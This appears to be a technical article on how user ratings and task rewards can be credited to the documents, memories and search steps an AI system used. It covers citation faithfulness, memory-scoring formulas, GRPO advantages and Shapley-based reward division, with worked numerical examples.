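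The table shows the share of correct answers on two datasets of questions that require combining facts from several articles. A program judged the answers, so the results measure correctness, not human approval.

| Change to the passage | Qwen-3 8B, HotpotQA | GPT-5.2, HotpotQA | Qwen-3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 69% | 54% |
| Removed | 28.5% | 48% | 39% |
| Replaced | 27% | 49% | 37% |
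| Duplicated | 58.5% | 67% | 51% |

The first column covers 200 questions, and the others cover 100 each. In a separate test on HotpotQA, Qwen answered 22% of questions correctly with no passages. Removing one important passage therefore took away most of the benefit of searching. Because the researchers looked for important passages, these numbers don't show the effect of removing a typical one.

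An exact copy did not change Qwen's accuracy on HotpotQA, but it slightly changed which passages the model reported using. In one case, the model gave the same correct answer but lowered its stated confidence from 0.9 to 0.5. A system that assigned credit based on these reports could change a document's credit even when the answer stayed the same.

Jain and Vedam also took 51 questions for which the search had found at least two necessary passages, and removed two of those passages separately and together. They scored how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduced, from 0 to 1. Removing one passage lowered the score by 0.205, removing the other lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493, more than the two separate losses combined.

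In seven questions (13.7% of the cases), the model did fine when either passage was removed but failed when both were. The researchers call these passages complementary, but they were redundant in their effect on the answer, since either one was enough. In one example, the model could identify a book series from an article about either the series or one of its books.

### Do models cite the sources they use?

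A model's citations don't always show which documents its answer depended on. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful if the cited document causally influenced the statement. By this definition, a correct citation is unfaithful if the model answered from memory, which Abbas and colleagues found that models sometimes do.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether copying a few words from a model's answer into a passage would make the model cite that passage. The model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage for each sentence of its answer. The researchers then took four consecutive words from a sentence, added them to the end of a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again.

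In one case, the model correctly wrote that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a fourth based on other web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model, mainly by rewarding correct answers, did no better, and one did slightly worse on the fourth dataset. The test was large enough that it would probably have detected an improvement of 7 percentage points.

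Khan and Bhuyan also showed how easily such a test can mislead. In another version, they added the words to a passage that the original answer already cited for a different sentence. Because they had chosen the passage this way, the original answer cited it in every case. The new answer cited it somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases, so adding the words had made citations to the passage less common. Without the original rate for comparison, the same result would look like an enormous effect in the other direction.

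The researchers acknowledge another interpretation of the main result, that the model may simply have been following instructions. They had told it to answer from the passages, and once they had added the words, the cartoon summary did contain part of the claim. The experiment shows that a few words can redirect a citation, but not which passage the model used to find the answer, before or after the change. Even a citation that stayed in place could be unfaithful if the model had answered from memory.

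Newer models do not necessarily cite more faithfully. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) describes a contest entry in which GPT-5.5 answered scientific questions from a mixture of relevant and irrelevant documents. GPT-5.5 was good at finding the relevant ones and generally led the leaderboard, but it scored only 0.417 for citation faithfulness, compared with 0.758 for a system designed to correct its own citations. The team read through examples and found that the details in GPT-5.5's answers typically did not come from the documents it had identified. A company that credited the cited documents for the success of these answers would often credit the wrong source.

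### Multiplying the rating by reliance

If citations are unreliable, a company could measure reliance by deleting documents and then use it to divide the rating:

credit = rating × reliance

This rule improves on giving every document the same credit because it gives nothing to an unused document, whatever the user thought of the answer, and gives more to a document that shaped most of the answer than to one that supplied a minor detail. Both numbers are also available without asking the user anything new. However, the user may have been judging a part of the answer that had nothing to do with the document.

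In the question about the cost of sending a parcel to Norway, the price list is accurate, and without it the assistant guesses the price wrong. But the company has also told the assistant to be thorough, so it adds several paragraphs about packing materials. The user only wanted the price and clicks thumbs-down.

Suppose that deleting the price list changes half of the answer, so its reliance is 0.5. We count a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, so an approval rate of 30% corresponds to an average rating of −0.4. These are invented approval rates for short and long answers:

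| Answer | Approval with the price list | Approval without it | True effect on the average rating | Average credit under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 20% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Long | 30% | 5% | +0.5 | −0.2 |

The price list helps in both cases, but the rule lowers its credit because of the long answer. More ratings would only bring its average credit closer to −0.2. If the company trained the assistant to avoid documents with negative credit, the assistant would stop using the price list, and approval of its long answers would fall from 30% to 5%.

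We can see where the error comes from by dividing the answer into parts. Let aⱼ be how much part *j* adds to the rating, and let ρⱼ be how much that part depends on the document. If the parts' effects on the rating simply add up, and the document contributes to each part in proportion to ρⱼ, then:

Correct credit = Σⱼ aⱼ × ρⱼ

Credit under the rule = (Σⱼ aⱼ) × (average of ρⱼ)

Suppose the correct price adds 1 to the user's opinion and depends entirely on the price list, while the extra paragraphs subtract 3 and don't depend on it at all. The price list should get a credit of 1 × 1 − 3 × 0 = 1, but the rule gives it (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1.

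The difference between the two formulas equals the number of parts times the covariance between aⱼ and ρⱼ, which measures whether the parts the user liked tend to be those that depended on the document. The rule is exact only when this covariance is zero. This attribution assumption often fails because people can like a fact and dislike the writing around it, or the other way round.

The error can also give a document too much credit. For example, a price list could get credit for an answer that relied on it but that the user liked only for its tidy table. In Search Arena, length and irrelevant citations were both associated with winning votes. Under the rule, some of the approval for such features would go to the documents the answer relied on most.

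A company can reduce the error from length by comparing each answer with others of the same length. If long answers average −0.6, an answer rated −0.4 is better than expected, and the price list's score is (−0.4 + 0.6) × 0.5, or +0.1. This correction works only for features that the company records. It can also hide a document's share of the blame for an overlong answer, such as when the price list contains hundreds of rates and the assistant copies them all.

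### Asking for a reason, or rating a second answer

The simplest extra data to collect would be a reason for the vote. If the user could choose "too long" after clicking thumbs-down, the company could attribute the vote to the instruction to "be thorough" rather than the price list, and change that instruction. If the user chose "wrong price", the company could look for the source of the sentence that gave the price, since ContextCite can measure how much a single statement relied on each source.

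A user's reason for a low rating keeps a document from being wrongly blamed, but it doesn't measure how much the document helped. The price list would get zero credit for the long answer, although it raised the average rating by 0.5. Users may also choose the first reason that seems to fit, and they can't report a wrong price if they don't know the right one. Few users are likely to give a reason, since most don't even click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

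Users can give more specific feedback when they see which pages an answer came from. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by agents that search and use websites. An average run had about 12 steps and five page visits, but only a quarter of the steps and 42% of the pages contained evidence needed to check the answer. Two researchers judged this from the logs, so the figures reflect what was useful for checking and don't directly measure what the agent relied on.

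Their system uses a language model to pick out the evidence pages and shows them as the agent saw them, with the same search terms and filters. About 80% of the pages it picked were ones the researchers had marked as evidence, and it found 86% of all such pages. If the agent searched for apartments in the wrong city, the user can correct the location on the page itself. In a study with 14 participants, the system significantly reduced the time people needed to complete their checks correctly. The system is a tool for checking answers, but a company could also record the corrections as feedback on particular steps.

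The company could measure the price list's contribution more directly by having the assistant answer the parcel question again without it, still following the instruction to be thorough, and asking other users to rate the result. The difference between the approval rates, 30% with the price list and 5% without it, is its benefit under those conditions. Users' dislike of long answers affects both rates, so the company would not mistake it for a fault in the price list.

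In this example, just over 30 ratings of each version would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 2 percentage points, such as 51% against 49%, would take almost 10,000 ratings of each. The company would also have to assign users to the versions at random and show some users an answer it expected to be worse. Few companies could do this for every document, but a company could test types of source, such as price lists or forum threads, across many questions.

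Miroyan and colleagues tested the effect of all web sources at once. On a version of their website meant for general questions, users compared answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search. The researchers switched off inline citations so voters could not reward an answer for having them. Of 544 votes, 143 favored the answer with search, 156 favored the one without, and 245 were ties.

Overall, the benefit of searching was too small to detect. But users significantly preferred the answers with search when they had asked for a fact, while the votes leaned toward the answers without search for tasks such as editing a text. The rating-times-reliance rule would have credited the retrieved pages whenever users liked an edited text that drew on them, even if users would have liked it just as much without the search.

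## Agent memories scored by task success

An agent that works for the same company for months can store what it learns, such as where a code repository keeps its version number or which steps solved an earlier problem. It then retrieves a few of these *memories* for each new task. Because an agent may use the same memory in hundreds of tasks, it can collect far more outcomes per memory than a search company gets for most documents. Several systems use these outcomes to learn which memories to retrieve. In nearly all the research, an automatic check determines whether the task succeeded, but its result, like a thumbs-up, applies to all the retrieved memories at once.

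### One outcome for every retrieved memory

The usual method gives each memory a value that represents its estimated usefulness. The agent retrieves memories that resemble the task and have high values, attempts the task, and then updates the value of every memory it retrieved. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, write the update as:

Q(new) = Q(old) + α × 1[retrieved] × (r − Q(old))

Here *r* is the outcome, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, and α is the learning rate. The middle term is 1 if the agent retrieved the memory and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1, a success moves a retrieved memory's value from 0.50 to 0.55, and a failure moves it to 0.45. All retrieved memories move toward the same number, whether the agent used them to solve the task or ignored them.

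Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, used this rule with language models whose weights stayed fixed. Across four benchmarks, the share of tasks solved at least once averaged 3.8 percentage points higher than with the best competing memory system. They also proved that a memory's value settles around the average outcome of the tasks for which the agent retrieves it. The value is therefore a reasonable forecast of those outcomes as long as the agent retrieves memories in the same way, but it does not show what would happen without the memory.

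*Spatial Memory Agent* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to questions about images. It replaced the learning rate with a running average that starts from a common value, so one lucky success doesn't give a new memory a very high score. The system also beat its competitors, but it still gives every retrieved memory the full reward.

### What a success ratio measures

Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, reduces the method to two counters per memory and tests it in simulations where the true usefulness of each memory is known. The resulting score, *Memory Worth*, is a success ratio:

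Memory Worth = successes with the memory / (successes + failures with the memory)

A memory with 80 successes and 20 failures scores 0.8, as does one with 8 successes and 2 failures, but the counters show that the second score rests on less evidence. Simsek states that the score measures association, not causation, and proposes using it to help decide which memories to check again or stop retrieving.

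In the main simulation, 100 memories had random utilities between 0 and 1. In each of 10,000 episodes, the agent retrieved eight memories at random, and its chance of success was their average utility plus noise. Across 20 runs with different random seeds, the average rank correlation between score and utility was 0.66 after 2,000 episodes and 0.89 after all 10,000. A rank correlation of 1 means two lists have the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

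The scores are nevertheless far from the utilities. A perfect memory shares each episode with seven others whose utilities average about 0.5, so its score tends to (1 + 3.5) / 8, or 0.56. A useless memory's score tends to 0.44. After 2,000 episodes, the typical error in a score is 0.04, a third of the gap between those two scores. By the end, the agent has retrieved each memory about 800 times, and the typical error is 0.018, which is small enough to get most of the order right.

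With an average pool, this range is too narrow for the thresholds in Simsek's experiment, which labels memories above 0.60 as high-value and those below 0.40 as low-value. Even the best and worst memories would cross these thresholds only by chance. Under the update rule with a fixed learning rate, the values also never stop fluctuating. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a 50% success rate, their standard deviation is about 0.11, almost as large as the gap between the best and worst memories.

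Dividing each episode's credit unevenly among the retrieved memories barely helped. When Simsek weighted the memories by their true utilities, which no real system would know, the final correlation rose only from 0.89 to 0.90. The weights change how much an episode counts toward a memory's ratio, but a success still counts as a success for every memory present.

In another test, the agent preferred memories with high scores, which could have led it to keep choosing the ones that scored well early. The correlation stayed at about 0.90. However, the scores differed little and only weakly affected the agent's choices, so a system that always retrieves the top few memories could behave very differently.

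### Useful memories that appear on hard tasks

Real agents retrieve memories selectively. Simsek simulated 70 general memories with random utilities and 30 specialist memories with a utility of 0.85. The agent retrieved the specialist memories only on hard tasks, where the base success rate was 28%, compared with 78% on easy tasks. The correlation between a memory's score and its utility fell to about −0.33, so ranking the memories by score was worse than ranking them at random.

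Suppose a specialist memory raises success on hard tasks from 28% to 40%, while another memory makes no difference on easy tasks, which succeed 78% of the time with or without it. The specialist memory will score 0.40, and the one that makes no difference will score 0.78.

Counting only hard tasks raised the correlation to about +0.14, still far below 0.89. Simsek attributes the rest of the gap to the low success rate on hard tasks, but random error is a more likely cause, since each memory has fewer episodes to count and only a small effect on each. A low success rate shared by all memories lowers their scores together and shouldn't put them in the wrong order. The simulation also provided the correct difficulty label for every task, which a company would have to guess.

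When people rate the output, a memory's score also depends on how readily the customer gives approval. An assistant uses its memories about a demanding customer only in that customer's tasks. If the customer rarely clicks thumbs-up, all these memories will score badly, including the ones that keep the customer from leaving. To correct for this, the company would have to compare the ratings for tasks that used a memory with the same customer's ratings for similar tasks that didn't.

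### A useful memory and its useless companion

Searches tend to retrieve memories about similar subjects together. Simsek tested this with 20 real sentences and an ordinary text-similarity search. No language model wrote answers, and a task counted as a success if the retrieved sentences contained the right keywords. One sentence explained how to reverse a list in Python, and another described Python's list methods in general, which didn't help with that task. Because the search retrieved both for the same questions, both had a score of 0.77 after 3,000 episodes. An outdated sentence about Czechoslovakia fell from 0.97 to 0.17 once the questions changed. The score could detect a memory that had become outdated, but it couldn't distinguish a useful memory from an unhelpful one retrieved with it.

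A more controlled simulation paired a memory of utility 0.90 with a companion of utility 0.05. The agent retrieved them together except in a chosen share of episodes, when it retrieved only the useful one. Simsek reports that both scored about 0.49 when they were always retrieved together, and 0.496 and 0.490 when the useful memory was retrieved alone in 10% of episodes. The useful memory scored 0.546 when it was always retrieved alone. Simsek expected that score to reach 0.90 eventually and concluded that 10,000 episodes were too few.

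More episodes would not help. According to the simulator's own formula, a memory of utility 0.90 among seven average ones gives a success rate of:

(0.90 + 7 × 0.50) / 8 = 0.55

The reported 0.546 is already almost there. When the companion takes one of the seven places, the success rate is:

(0.90 + 0.05 + 6 × 0.50) / 8 = 0.494

The useful memory's score is a mixture of these two rates, while the companion's is always 0.494.

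| Episodes without the companion | Useful memory's score | Companion's score | Success without the companion minus success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.494 | 0.494 | unknown |
| 10% | 0.499 | 0.494 | 0.056 |
| 30% | 0.511 | 0.494 | 0.056 |
| 50% | 0.522 | 0.494 | 0.056 |

The last column separates the two memories as long as they are sometimes retrieved separately. Replacing the companion with an average memory raises success by 0.056. Each memory's utility counts for an eighth of the total, so the companion's utility is 8 × 0.056, or 0.45, lower than the average of 0.50, which gives the correct value of 0.05. Success is 0.55 when the useful memory is retrieved with seven average ones, so its utility is 8 × 0.55 − 7 × 0.50, or 0.90.

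Simsek reports that the scores separated meaningfully only when about 30% of episodes split the pair, and warns that this figure is specific to the simulator. The formula has no such threshold. The gap between the two scores equals the difference in the last column multiplied by the share of episodes that split the pair, so when that share is 10%, the gap is only a tenth of the difference.

The comparison takes more episodes when the memories rarely appear separately. If they appear separately 10% of the time, the agent needs about 6,900 episodes with the useful memory for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they appear separately half the time, it needs about 2,500.

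### An assumption that would make every score equal

Simsek proves that a memory's Memory Worth converges to the success rate of the episodes in which the agent retrieved that memory. The proof uses six assumptions, and Simsek identifies the third, A3, as the main one to check in practice. Under A3, whether the agent retrieves a memory is independent of whether the task succeeds, given the history so far.

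Read literally, A3 defeats the purpose of the score. If retrieving a memory is independent of success, then:

P(success | memory retrieved) = P(success)

If A3 held, every memory's score would tend to the overall success rate, and the scores could not rank the memories. Simsek writes that random retrieval satisfies A3 exactly. But in the simulation, retrieving a perfect memory raises the chance of success from 50% to about 56%, so A3 is false there, and the scores work only for that reason.

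Random retrieval guarantees that the choice of a memory is independent of everything else that affects the outcome, such as the difficulty of the task and the quality of the other memories. When this independence holds, a higher score indicates a more useful memory, but it does not hold in the simulations with hard tasks and companion memories.

The convergence proof still holds without A3, at least when all retrieved memories have equal weight. It requires that the agent keep retrieving the memory and that the success rate with that memory stay constant. But without A3, the theorem guarantees only that the counter will measure this rate accurately, whatever caused it.

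### When exploration makes credit worse

Yang, Chen and colleagues express the same limit as a formula for the error. Let μ be the average outcome when the agent retrieves a memory, and let θ be the memory's effect, meaning the average outcome with it minus the average without it when everything else is the same. If a memory's value is its average outcome over *n* independent retrievals, and σ² is the variance of those outcomes, then:

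Expected squared error = (μ − θ)² + σ² / n

More data shrinks only the second term. The first has two parts. One is the success rate the agent would have had anyway, which does little harm if it is the same for all memories, because it doesn't change their ranking. The other is bias from factors such as hard tasks and useful companion memories, which can change the ranking. Yang and colleagues call a memory a *memory-reward trap* if it has no positive effect but its average outcome is still better than the agent's success rate without it.

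They tested whether exploration helps by filling 10% of an agent's initial memory with irrelevant entries. Over ten rounds of training with MemRL, these entries received an average of 3.7 updates that raised their value. When rarely used memories got a bonus so that the agent would try them more often, the average rose to 7.2 and the final success rate fell from 79.2% to 78.4%.

This is consistent with the companion example, in which the agent needed separate retrievals. Exploration creates useful variation, but the update rule doesn't use it. When the agent tries an irrelevant memory alongside good ones and succeeds, the rule raises the irrelevant memory's value without accounting for how often the agent succeeds when that memory is absent.

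Yang and colleagues' own system keeps at most four memories per task, including the most efficient success and the latest failure. Irrelevant memories received 2.4 positive updates, and the success rate was 82.0%. Having fewer values to learn leaves fewer opportunities for error, but the system still credits each retrieved memory with the shared outcome, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't fully solve the credit assignment problem.

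### Letting a model divide the credit

A language model could read the run and judge how much each memory contributed. *CoEvo-Mem* (2026) describes a system that does this, giving each memory a score between 0 and 1 and multiplying the shared reward by that score. This is similar to multiplying a rating by reliance, and it can go wrong for the same reason.

It also treats successes and failures unevenly. If a failed task has a reward of 0, the product is 0 for every memory, however the model divided the blame. If the task succeeds, the product for a memory that the model scores at 0 is also 0, as it would be after a failure, even if the memory was just irrelevant to that task.

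Dividing the blame matters because the same failure can have different causes. *HiMPO* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that keep rewriting a summary of their work. Two of its example runs end in a wrong answer. In one, a tool returns false information and the agent records it accurately, so the summary is not at fault. In the other, the tool returns the right information, but the agent leaves the key fact out of the summary.

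One method compares how likely the model is to give the correct answer with the agent's new summary and with its previous one, all else equal, and credits the agent with the difference. Recording a false tool result earns little credit or blame, because the tool's output is still in view either way. On a set of search questions, the method raised the share of exactly correct answers by 2.2 percentage points over a similar method without this comparison. But it needs the correct answer during training, which a thumbs-down doesn't provide.

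### Replaying a decision without one memory

A more direct method is to run the agent with and without a memory. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, did this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Their memories are notes on earlier parts of the same task, such as a failed action or the location of an object. For each test, they restored the simulation to a saved state, let the agent continue with a memory and without it, and subtracted the results:

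credit = result with S and the memory − result with S alone

Here *S* is the set of other memories in use. The researchers varied *S* from no memories to nearly all of them, because a memory may be valuable alone but redundant alongside others.

In 1,041 such comparisons from 45 tasks, 86.9% of the memories tested made no measurable difference, but the shared-outcome rule would have updated them anyway. Memories were worth more after a failed action (0.176 on average) than at other times (0.029). Their similarity to the current situation, which most systems use to choose memories, was almost uncorrelated with their credit (−0.011).

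Replaying every decision would be too slow for a working agent, so Guo and colleagues trained a small model to predict the credits. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the measured credits on new tasks. Even so, the agent succeeded on 86.6% of 134 new tasks when memories were chosen by these predictions, compared with 65.7% for BM25 and 82.8% for the best competing system. A version that also used explicit signs of failure scored 84.3%. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, BM25 did slightly better, so the benefit may be smaller for stronger models.

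The main limitation is that the environment must be restorable, as a simulated kitchen is and a sent email isn't. For written answers, a company could generate a second answer without the memory and ask people to rate both. If most memories make no difference there either, many pairs will be nearly identical, and the company could save money by having people rate only the pairs that differ.

Removing one memory at a time can also miss redundant harmful memories, such as two copies of a customer's old address, just as it gives redundant documents no credit. In *MeClear*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such memories using Shapley credit, which splits the harm between the copies. They planted harmful memories in long dialogues and estimated the credits by adding the retrieved memories in random orders. The method found 85.9% of the planted memories. Removing the memories it identified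 as harmful for the current question restored the correct result in 82.3% of tasks, 25.5 percentage points more than with leave-one-out credit.

Adding ten memories one at a time in 20 random orders takes up to 200 runs for a single task. A company could do this for an important automatic test, but it could hardly ask people to rate 200 versions of an answer.

### Scoring sets of memories

Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *UPLIFTMEM*, avoid dividing the outcome in the first place. They run the agent on the same task with a set of memories and with none, and define the set's *uplift* as the difference:

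uplift(S) = result with S − result without memory

Subtracting the agent's result without memory keeps memories from getting credit for success on easy tasks. A model learns to predict this uplift for whole sets of memories, and the agent builds a set by adding memories that raise the prediction. A memory's value therefore depends on which ones the agent has already chosen, so a second copy of an address may add nothing.

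The agent normally gets feedback only on the sets it retrieves, so it may never find out that it has underestimated another set. The system therefore makes extra training runs, called *probes*, and chooses the ones most likely to change a decision. Suppose it predicts that one set is better than another by μ, and a probe would typically shift this prediction by *s*. The expected benefit of the probe is:

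s × [φ(t) − t × Φ(−t)], where t = |μ| / s

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions. If *s* is 0.1, a probe is worth 0.040 when the two sets look equally good, but only 0.0008 when one leads by 0.2. With that lead, the result would probably not change the choice.

The researchers tested this on questions about when an assistant should rely on or ignore its memories of a user. Two small models decided correctly 41.7% and 44.4% of the time with the original retrieval methods, and 66.5% and 68.8% with the new one. Scoring sets instead of separate memories accounted for about 9 points of the improvement. Choosing probes by their expected benefit beat choosing them at random by 10.6 and 13.9 points.

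The gains were less consistent on complete tasks. On a coding benchmark, the larger model solved 42.7% of problems both with the new method and with randomly chosen memories.

Each probe requires an extra run, and each task also needs a run without memory. With human ratings, someone would have to rate the answers from these runs too. For written answers, the company could show different versions to different users, but a single thumbs-up with memory and a single thumbs-down without it could reflect a difference between the two users. The company would have to average many ratings to estimate the uplift reliably. The probe formula would then be useful for choosing which sets to have people rate.

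### Withholding memories at random

*RegimeCouncil* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method best suited to human ratings, which needs no replays or second answers. In its setting, an assistant has stored facts about a user, some of which are no longer true. The user may complain or click thumbs-down without saying what has changed. For each question, the system decides whether to use the stored fact or answer without it, occasionally choosing at random (a 5% exploration rate).

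It then applies inverse-propensity weighting to the outcome *u*, where *p* is the probability that it would use the fact:

estimated benefit = u / p if it used the fact, and −u / (1 − p) if it did not

Suppose *p* is 0.95, and the user approves 60% of answers that use an old address and 70% of those that don't. A thumbs-up counts as 1.05 when the assistant used the address and as −20 when it didn't. The average over all answers is 0.60 − 0.70, or −0.10, which is the address's true effect on the approval rate.

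The drawbacks are that some users get an answer the company expects to be worse, and that the estimates are noisy. In this example, the company would need about 11,500 ratings to detect the effect as reliably as before. If it withheld the address half the time, about 2,000 would be enough, but many more users would get the answer it expects to be worse.

Kang and colleagues apply two rules to the estimates. The first uses the latest outcome for the fact in question. The second adds up the last 32 outcomes for all facts, since several may change at once when a user moves. The system normally follows the first rule and switches to the second when the second has recently done better. The weighting gives the right answer only on average, so the first rule loses its main advantage by relying on a single outcome. Under that rule, a success with the stored fact always counts in the fact's favor,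 even if the assistant would have succeeded without it.

In 30 simulated settings, the system answered 68.9% of questions correctly, compared with 63.2% for the pooled rule alone and 68.5% for a simple rule that followed whichever of the two had recently done better. The feedback came from benchmark answers, not users. When its two rules disagreed, a version that gets clean feedback on both answers was typically 7.3 points more accurate than the better rule. Flipping 10% of the feedback at random reduced this lead to 1.0 point, and careless thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings could have a similar effect.

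That other version generates an answer in the background without the stored fact and judges it by the same feedback. This can work if the user writes "I live in Munich now," because the company can check both answers against the correction. It doesn't work with only a thumbs-down, which applies just to the answer the user saw.

RegimeCouncil decides on one stored fact at a time, and Kang and colleagues leave dividing credit among several memories to future work. A natural extension would withhold each retrieved memory independently, which would also produce the varied sets that the rank condition for whole-page scores requires. Redundant memories would still be a problem. If two memories contain the old address and the agent withholds each 10% of the time, removing one helps only when the other is also missing, so each would appear to cause a tenth of the harm. Withholding each half the time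 would raise that share to half.

GitHub (2026) has shown that random withholding works with real users, though it withheld the whole memory store rather than individual memories. GitHub's Copilot coding agents save facts about a repository and use them in later tasks on the same repository. In a randomized test, developers merged 90% of the code changes proposed by agents with access to memories and 83% of those proposed by agents without it. Access to memories also raised positive feedback on the agents' code reviews from 75% to 77%. Both differences were highly statistically significant.

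Testing a single memory would take far more data. About 370 proposed changes in each group are enough to detect a rise from 83% to 90%. If that 7-point rise came equally from ten memories, detecting the effect of removing one would take about 30,000 changes in each group. Since GitHub lets agents use a memory only in the repository where they created it, hardly any memory would reach that many. GitHub could instead withhold a whole type of memory, such as notes on naming conventions, at random across many repositories.

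## Search agents trained on a reward for the final answer

A *search agent* reasons, sends a query to a search engine, reads the results, and repeats this until it writes an answer. A company that trains one can run it on the same question as often as it likes, which makes comparisons much easier than in GitHub's test of its agents' memories, where each task came up only once. In most research on training search agents, a program, not a person, scores the answer by comparing it with a reference answer. As with a thumbs-up, the company gets a single number for a run with several searches and wants to know which searches helped.

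### One score for every token

The usual training method is *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The agent attempts each question several times, and run *i* gets a reward *rᵢ*, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The run's *advantage* compares its reward with those of the whole group:

advantage(i) = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

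If two of eight runs are right, those two each get an advantage of +1.62, and the other six each get −0.54. Training then makes every token the agent wrote in a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Older methods train a second model to predict rewards during the run, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that GRPO saves the memory that model would need.

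Giving every token in a run the same advantage penalizes good searches when the final answer is wrong. Suppose an agent is asked where the country with the code ISO 3166-2:CV is located. In one run, it learns that the code belongs to Cape Verde and finds a page that places the country in the central Atlantic, but it answers "Cape Verde" instead of giving the location. Both searches were right, yet both get an advantage of −0.54. In another run, the agent sends the same query twice before finding the location and answering correctly, so the useless repeat gets +1.62.

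GRPO also provides no learning signal from a question when every run fails, because all the rewards equal the mean and all the advantages are zero. In *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 8,192 groups of eight runs. In 3,285 of those groups (40%), every answer was wrong, although some runs may have found much better documents than others.

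A company can also use GRPO with human approval by having a reward model score the answers. *DeepSeekMath* argues that GRPO suits reward models well because they learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. Such scores rarely tie exactly, but dividing by the standard deviation creates another problem. If six answers score 0.50 and two score 0.51, the advantages are again −0.54 and +1.62. A difference that may be pure noise in the reward model then influences training as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

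### When dividing a reward again does no harm

The obvious remedy is to replace the single reward with a separate one for each step. That sounds risky, because nobody knows the right shares, but a simple argument limits the damage. Suppose a run earns a reward *R*, and the developer splits it into shares *c₁* to *c_T* for its *T* steps, so that:

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T = R

Every run still has the same total reward, so each policy's average total is unchanged and the best policy is still the best. A poor division of the reward may slow learning.

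One way to get such shares is to predict the reward after every step and credit each step with the change in the prediction. Let *pₜ* be the prediction after step *t*, with *p₀* set to 0 and *p_T* set to the actual reward. Then:

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_T − p_T₋₁) = p_T − p₀ = R

Each intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out in a *telescoping sum*. If the predictions for a successful run are 0.3, 0.7 and finally 1, the shares are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If the first prediction is badly wrong, at 0.9, the shares become 0.9, −0.2 and 0.3, which still add up to 1.

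Researchers developed this idea, called *return decomposition*, for robots and games before they applied it to language models. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, train a network to score any part of a run and take differences between successive scores. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, start from a more direct approach, which looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals. It minimizes the average over runs of:

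(R − sum of the predicted step rewards)²

This is the additive assumption from whole-page scores, applied to steps instead of documents. Ren and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because a developer has far fewer scores than steps, so step rewards can fit the scores and still be useless for training. They instead predict the total from a random sample of *K* steps, which favors step rewards that differ little within a run. With *K* = 1 and runs of equal length, each step's reward becomes the average score of the runs that contained it, divided by the number of steps. Apart from that division, this is how Memory Worth scores an agent's memories, and there a useless memory got almost the same score as the useful one retrieved with it.

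### Dividing a reward model's score among words

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides a reward model's score, which predicts human approval, among the words of an answer. It uses the attention weights in the reward model's last layer, so a word that gets 10% of the attention gets 10% of the score. This takes almost no extra computation, but every share has the same sign as the score, so a good sentence in an answer with a negative score can't get positive credit.

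*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Shapley values, which can be negative. It blanks out different combinations of words, phrases or sentences and scores what remains with the reward model. It treats neighboring parts as blocks to limit the number of combinations. Training with these values reached high scores faster than training with a single reward at the end or with attention-based shares.

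Faster learning doesn't show that the shares are right, though. Chan and colleagues also tried dividing the score evenly among all the words, which adds no information about which words mattered. These are the average rewards during training:

| Task | Whole score at the end | Even shares | Attention-based shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
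| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, dividing the reward evenly produced most of the gain, probably because frequent small rewards are easier to learn from than one large reward at the end. On the movie reviews, dividing it evenly did worse than not dividing it, so how the reward was divided clearly mattered.

The promise that a division is harmless can also fail when a method calculates the shares from the finished answer. Common training methods credit an action only with the rewards that come after it, because an action normally can't change rewards the agent has already received. But here a later sentence can change an earlier sentence's share, and these training methods don't credit the later sentence with that change.

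Suppose an assistant has written a sentence that gives the right price, which is worth 1 point by itself. Its second sentence can repeat the price, which adds nothing, or give a customs tip, which adds 0.2 points.

| Second sentence | Total score | First sentence's Shapley share | Second sentence's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the price | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gives a customs tip | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

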